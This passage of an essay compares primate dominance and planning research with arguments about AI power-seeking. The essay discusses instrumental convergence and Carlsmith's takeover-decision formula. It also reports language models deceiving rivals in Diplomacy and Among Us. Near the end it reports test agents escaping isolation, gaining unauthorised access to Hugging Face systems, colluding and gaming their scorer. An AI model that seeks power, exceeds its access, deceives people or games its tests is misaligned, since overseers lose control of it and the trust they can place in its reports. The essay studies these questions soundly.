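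A stricter test offers several objects that have all brought rewards. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of this kind with children. Those under five remembered which problem they had seen but chose at random between two valued objects. Boeckle's team, which included Suddendorf, tested crows that had learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. A crow saw one apparatus with food in it, chose from five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows had learned this sequence only with the stick, but the test required the stone or the hook.

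Four of the nine crows completed the training. In ten test trials each, they chose correctly nine, seven, seven and three times, where chance would give two. A general preference for one tool can't explain this, because the correct tool kept changing. But a crow could also succeed without thinking ahead, if remembering the stone apparatus simply brought the stone to mind. To help test this, Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that is thinking ahead should then ignore the stone and take the small piece of apple offered.

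Research on planning for future needs is just as unsettled. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* cites experiments in which scrub-jays and Eurasian jays stored food for a hunger they didn't currently feel, which counts against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. It also reports criticism of such studies and failed replications.

Planning for a contest over rank is also hard because a rival may fight or back down, and an ally may help or desert. To test whether primates prepare for more than one outcome, Suddendorf and Jonathan Redshaw dropped a reward into a tube that forks into two exits. An animal that covers both exits with its hands is sure to catch the reward. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that five of 14 apes and monkeys covered both exits at some point without training, but all five went back to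 covering one.

Jan Engelmann and colleagues thought covering both exits might be physically awkward for chimpanzees, so they gave them a different task. A stone falling through a tube could knock food off one of two platforms, and the chimpanzees could hold the platforms steady. When the stone might land on either platform, they held both in 72 per cent of trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf point out that they also held both in 49 per cent of trials when only one was in danger. The extra 23 percentage points could come from foresight, or from the tube's second exit drawing attention to the second piece of food.

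### Planning a rise in rank

The longest wait in these experiments was 17 hours. In the wild, *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* found that males' long calls indicate where they will travel over about the next day. The struggles at Arnhem and Mahale lasted months or years, but nothing in them clearly shows a male planning that far ahead. A long campaign can be a series of short steps, each with its own reward. Luit displayed at Yeroen day after day, and each time Yeroen gave way a little, Luit had a reason to do it again. Kalunde's changes of partner also brought him grooming and meat.

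Better evidence would be an animal giving up something now for an advantage it can get only much later. For instance, a male might spend months grooming and defending an adolescent who is still too weak to help him, while neglecting stronger males who would return the favor at once. Affection could explain that too, but a crippling injury to the adolescent could help separate the two explanations. A male who had been preparing for a takeover should then turn to someone else, while a male acting from affection might not. Fieldworkers would have to write down their prediction before the takeover, because after a male has won, almost anything he did beforehand can look like preparation.

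An experiment could borrow the design of the crow study. A sanctuary would sometimes house one of its top males elsewhere for a week, and keepers would hang up his picture three days before he left. The third-ranking male would need a different ally that week depending on which male was away. Over many months, he could learn by reward whom to groom when a familiar picture appears. The test would therefore be the first time keepers hang up the picture of a male who has never been away. If the third-ranking male then began to court the ally he would need in that male's absence, he would be preparing for a contest he had never experienced.

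## What does the animal evidence imply for artificial agents?

A male chimpanzee can want high rank without any plan for reaching it, because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted it. An artificial system has no such ancestors. In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, of Facebook, argued from this difference that people have little reason to fear a power-hungry machine. Their argument, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, relies heavily on animals. It has four premises:

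1. The drive to dominate others evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce.
2. This drive is separate from intelligence, so an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other.
3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
4. Nothing else will make AI systems seek dominance, unless people build them to.

If all four premises are true, AI systems will not seek dominance unless people build them to. Zador and LeCun never state the fourth, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. They accept that AI may bring new weapons and put people out of work, and reject only an unintended takeover.

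### How the premises fare

Research on primates mostly supports the first premise, since male chimpanzees probably inherit at least part of their desire to compete. But food, matings and earlier victories may strengthen that desire during a male's lifetime, which matters for machines that learn.

To support the second premise, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They point out that orangutans live mostly alone and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while males of both kinds fight over females. They conclude that the drive to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The evidence on testosterone is less consistent than they imply, but male elephants become more competitive during musth, which suggests that competitiveness can change without any change in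 intelligence.

But every animal in these comparisons inherited some drives from its ancestors. So although the comparisons show that intelligence does not determine how competitive an evolved animal is, they can't show how an intelligent agent would behave if it had inherited no desires about rank.

The third premise is true of most AI systems but not of all machines, because the robots that learned to dim their lights near food did so through selection. Some researchers think competition between companies now subjects ordinary AI systems to a similar kind of selection. The fourth premise is the weakest, since an agent might seek power just because power is useful.

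### A robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun shared the article online, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, where each action leads and what reward it brings. A robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a chance *p* that a person will switch it off on the way, but it has a button that switches off the person first. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so pressing is the best action whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

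Zador objected that people would retaliate. Suppose pressing the button gives somebody else a reason to stop the robot, and that they succeed with probability *r*. Pressing is worthwhile only if *r* is smaller than *p*, the probability that the robot will be shut down if it doesn't press. A robot that faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown should not take a 20 per cent risk of retaliation to avoid it.

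LeCun thought that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards, which he compared to the brakes on a car. If the robot's penalty for harming a person is larger than its reward for delivering the coffee, it will never press the button. He added that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. But many goals people give AI systems, such as making money, are never finished.

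Russell replied that designers often choose the wrong objective. LeCun had cited Facebook, which once maximised clicks and later stopped, as an example of people correcting an objective when problems appear. Russell thought the same case showed that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective in the first place. The example supports both points. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio concluded that the dispute depended on whether people can reliably give AI systems the right values.

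In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) complains that nobody in the debate asked the right question, which is how likely seeking power is to be an agent's best strategy, or one it will learn. Russell's robot shows that an agent can seek power without desiring power for its own sake, so the fourth premise is not true in general, but we can't tell from this example how many real systems will be like the robot.

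### Why primates offer little evidence on this route

LeCun also cited animals in arguing against Russell. He claimed that goals an agent adopts only as a means to other goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans and other solitary animals would try to dominate too. But an orangutan that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others. An agent that sought power only for its usefulness wouldn't seek it in that situation either, so the example can't show that such goals are weak.

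To test in animals whether planning alone leads to power-seeking, we would need an animal with good foresight, a goal that power would serve and no inherited desire for rank, and primatologists don't have one. A chimpanzee's inherited desire for rank is enough to explain why he competes for the top position. If a species with little foresight never treats power as a means, that isn't evidence about how an agent that can plan months ahead would behave.

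Natural selection may have given animals a desire for rank because they can't work out what rank is good for. An agent that could predict the benefits of power would not need this desire to seek it. So animals' dependence on such drives is no reason to think every power-seeker needs them.

The closest animal evidence comes from the apes that saved a plastic pipe to use later as a tool, because their interest in the pipe was surely not inherited. But they had already used the pipe to get grapes, so the experiments may show only how reward makes a means attractive.

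### Three claims about power

The idea behind Russell's robot is known as instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
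- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI would go to such extremes to gain power, and he thinks the usual arguments establish much less.

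The animal evidence gives some support to Goal Realization, since high rank brings food to females and mates to males. But animals share the same few goals, so they can't show that power helps with the much wider range of goals that people might give an AI system. Power also doesn't always help animals. The chimpanzee Luit's return to the top at Arnhem brought him almost no matings and ended in his death.

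Many animals pursue power because selection gave them a desire for it. The argument about AI depends on agents pursuing power because it is useful. Animal behaviour can't confirm that step, so it gives Goal Pursuit less support than it might seem to.

Humans are the only primates that have been able to disempower a whole species. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich recall Russell's "gorilla problem": the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Few people want to dominate gorillas, and humans gained this control mostly while pursuing land and other resources. An agent can evidently disempower others, then, without a drive to rule them. But this is a single case, and humans inherited many of the desires that led to it.

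### Counting possible goals

In 2021 Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that power-seeking is usually the best strategy. Their theorems concern actions that keep more options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Its reward depends only on the final state. If we assign four different rewards to these states in every possible order, shutting down earns the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, and the agent does better by staying on in the rest.

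Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine of the 12 states, it contains the top-ranked state in three-quarters of the possible rankings. The same reasoning then implies that most agents would give up the outside world to count sheep. A sensible agent would probably see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same thing, and if so, the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent will do.

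We also learn little about the agents people train by counting all possible rewards. Training doesn't give an AI system motives at random, just as evolution didn't give chimpanzees a random selection from everything an animal could want. We need to know which motives training favours.

### When is a bid for power worth the risk?

In 2024 Carlsmith proposed a framework for deciding when an AI system would have reason to attempt a takeover. The system must be able to plan, act on its plans and include takeover among the options it considers. It must also care about the future beyond its immediate task. For example, a takeover that takes longer than five minutes would not help a system deliver coffee within five minutes.

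Even then, the attempt has to beat the system's best alternative. Carlsmith gives no formula, but one simple version is that the system makes the attempt if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of success, *S* and *F* are the values of success and failure, *I* is its reluctance to use the necessary means, such as lying or harming people, and *B* is the value of its best harmless alternative. The table uses *S* = 100 and *F* = −50.

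| Chance of success | Reluctance | Best alternative | Value of the attempt | Worth attempting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60 | 25 | No |
| 80% | 0 | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| 80% | 20 | 60 | 50 | No |
| 99% | 0 | 95 | 98.5 | Yes |

In the last row, the system is already nearly satisfied, but success is so likely that a slight gain is enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on this kind of case, where a system could take over easily and in many ways. If success is less certain, the system's attitude to failure and its scruples matter much more.

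The calculation resembles van Schaik and colleagues' model of coalitions, but the males in that model don't need to calculate anything. For them, an inherited desire that rewards each small step can replace a long-term plan. An AI system could also do without a plan if its training gave it a similar desire.

### Could training supply the motive?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Training could therefore make a means to reward attractive in itself, as the token became for the raven in Lind's model. Thorstad describes an artificial agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well as the opened chests, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

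If an AI system often succeeds at its training tasks by first getting more money, access or computing time, it could come to value these in the same way. Such a motive would require neither agentic planning nor strategic awareness, and it might continue after the task was over. Developers can also train against it by penalising a system that takes access it doesn't need.

Thorstad expects mistakes like the key-collecting to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. This is plausible for keys, which are useful only for opening things. But access and money are useful almost everywhere, so varied training might strengthen a preference for them.

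Language models also learn by imitating text written by people, who are products of natural selection even if, as Zador and LeCun said, AI systems are not. That text describes a great deal of rivalry, flattery and betrayal, so a model that predicts it well must be able to predict what an ambitious person would do next. This ability doesn't make the model ambitious, but a model deployed as an agent might still behave as an ambitious person would in its position.

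Human text also contains moral scruples. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that such models understand morality too well to misread a goal so badly. But the response is evidence only of how the model answers when asked, since a system could know that an action is wrong and still do it if that helped it succeed.

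### Natural selection or breeding?

Companies copy and develop the AI systems that do well and drop the rest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this is a form of natural selection and will make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich explain that he relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems appear to meet all three. Since selection has made most animals put their own survival first, Hendrycks expects it to do the same to AI systems.

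Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, so many breeds are meek. A population is domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction, and becomes feral when they lose that control. Humans still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated. They don't think that makes it safe, because people have also bred dogs to fight.

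In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) notes that thousands of years of breeding haven't removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle and pigs, which still kick and struggle when distressed. An AI system has no wild ancestor, so developers may have no such instinct to remove. He also denies that ruthless companies must make ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety. But passengers hear about crashes, while users of an AI system may not find out if it behaves well only during tests.

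Hendrycks might answer that a selfish system could avoid elimination by hiding its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the system is already selfish, so it can't explain how selfishness begins. In McNally and Jackson's model, refusing to help known cheats favours hidden ones, which suggests a way round the objection. Developers who discard every system they catch misbehaving could similarly favour systems whose misbehaviour their tests miss. But that misbehaviour need not involve a desire for power.

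AI developers may have less control over their systems' reproduction than dog breeders have over their dogs'. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes a paper's argument that breeders have selected for traits that don't affect this control. Developers will probably select AI systems for their cognitive capacity, which may weaken it. The paper's abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment. In ecosystem scenarios, according to the abstract, even very simple systems reliably evolve cheating and deception.

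In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures, in silicon as well as in biology. He is more sceptical of instrumental convergence, because it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He and Hendrycks agree that superintelligent systems competing and copying themselves without human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether ordinary market competition comes close to those conditions.

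### Coalitions in a board game

Researchers have also watched artificial agents make and break alliances. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and are free to break their promises, so they need shifting coalitions like those at Mahale.

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Its designers had tried to make it largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later described cases in which it deceived people. In one, playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Nobody has clearly observed this kind of secret dealing with two rivals in chimpanzees.

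Cicero's designers built it for Diplomacy, but in 2025 Alex Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose language models play the game against one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely through deception. In one game, it drew Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which was impossible, then betrayed Claude and won.

In the same year, Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested 18 language models on a version of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to kill the other players without being identified. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

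These results show that language models can do much of what coalition politics requires. They are weak evidence about motive, because the models had to seek control or hide their identity under the rules. People supplied the motive here, as natural selection did for primates. An agent that sought power when its task didn't call for it would be better evidence that power-seeking can arise as a means to other goals.

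### Seven hundred agents and a test score

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produced the report jointly with Redwood Research.

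About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some joined to get shared infrastructure or credentials.

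The agents gained access to computers that nobody had authorised them to use, which was power-seeking in the same sense as for animals, whether or not the agents thought of it as power. Some also influenced what other agents did. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others pressed fellow agents to join risky experiments.

But the agents' written reasoning suggests that many did treat access as a means to an end. If so, the attack is a clearer case of the instrumental route than anything in the primate literature, because investigators can't read a chimpanzee's reasoning. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour, though, and Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

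A learned habit could explain part of the behaviour. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the behaviour in July may have been rewarded earlier. The investigation did not cover how training had produced it. Cecilia Heyes made the same complaint about wild primates, whose training histories nobody has recorded, but OpenAI could examine much of its agents' history.

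Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, and they were not competing for rank. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers". Among animals, we would expect such sacrifices mainly between relatives or between partners who return favours. A theory of AI motives based on the chimpanzee's desire for rank would not have predicted this behaviour.

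The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's answer, because the moral understanding a model shows in conversation may not control what it does as an agent.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A reader commented that "rogue agency" might be the wrong term for a system that was just trying very hard to complete its task. The two views are compatible, because Russell's robot also comes to press the button by trying very hard to complete its task. The incident supports Goal Pursuit for at least some agents under pressure to pass a test. It doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents' aims seem to have mostly concerned the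 scorer, and they tried to hide evidence from it much more than from people.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. We can't tell from this count how common such behaviour is without knowing how often agents behaved properly. Whiten and Byrne's collection had the same problem.

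### What no chimpanzee can do

A chimpanzee needs allies because he can't copy himself. Of three males with fighting strengths of 10, 7 and 5, the weakest can't beat the strongest without a partner, who will want something in return. If he could make two copies of himself, the three would have a combined strength of 15, and they might want the same thing. Copies of an AI system can still have conflicting aims if each has its own task, but the agents in July often cooperated despite this. Copying can also make failure less harmful. Luit died after losing his allies, while an AI system may lose little if other copies survive.

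Copying also helps researchers, because they can put the same artificial agent in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time. Nobody could do that with the baboon who stared across the valley, so that stare still has many possible explanations.

Language gives an agent more ways to build a coalition. A capuchin can recruit an ally only if the ally sees its signal, and it can ask for help only in the present fight. An agent with language can make a secret offer to somebody far away, promise a reward for next month and describe a rival its ally has never met. It can learn who is friends with whom by asking, without watching their quarrels for years. But its messages can leave a record for investigators to read.

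An AI system also starts with far more general knowledge than a monkey or an ape. A young baboon has to learn the ranks and friendships of its own group, which would be of little use in another group. A language model has learned from accounts of elections, coups, frauds and company takeovers, so it might recognise an opportunity it has never met before. An animal that relies on trial and error needs to meet similar situations repeatedly. Simple rules can produce realistic coalitions in GrooFiWorld because the agents keep meeting the same companions. It is much less clear that such rules would let an agent deceive a complicated institution when it has only one chance.

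Rank among acquaintances is a different kind of power from control over an institution. An alpha male has to be present to make others give way, and he can lose his position quickly if his ally deserts him. A person who runs a bank or a ministry controls the actions of thousands of strangers through contracts, accounts and laws, without being present. Physical strength is little help in getting that control, so an AI system's lack of a body is less of a disadvantage than it would be in the Arnhem chimpanzee colony. But institutions can also limit their members with audits, passwords and courts, which chimpanzees don't have.

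People can hand over this kind of control without a struggle, for instance by letting an AI system approve payments or choose which projects to fund. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to delegate more and more decisions. An AI system could then hold a great deal of power it never sought, and its motives would matter most when people tried to take that power back.
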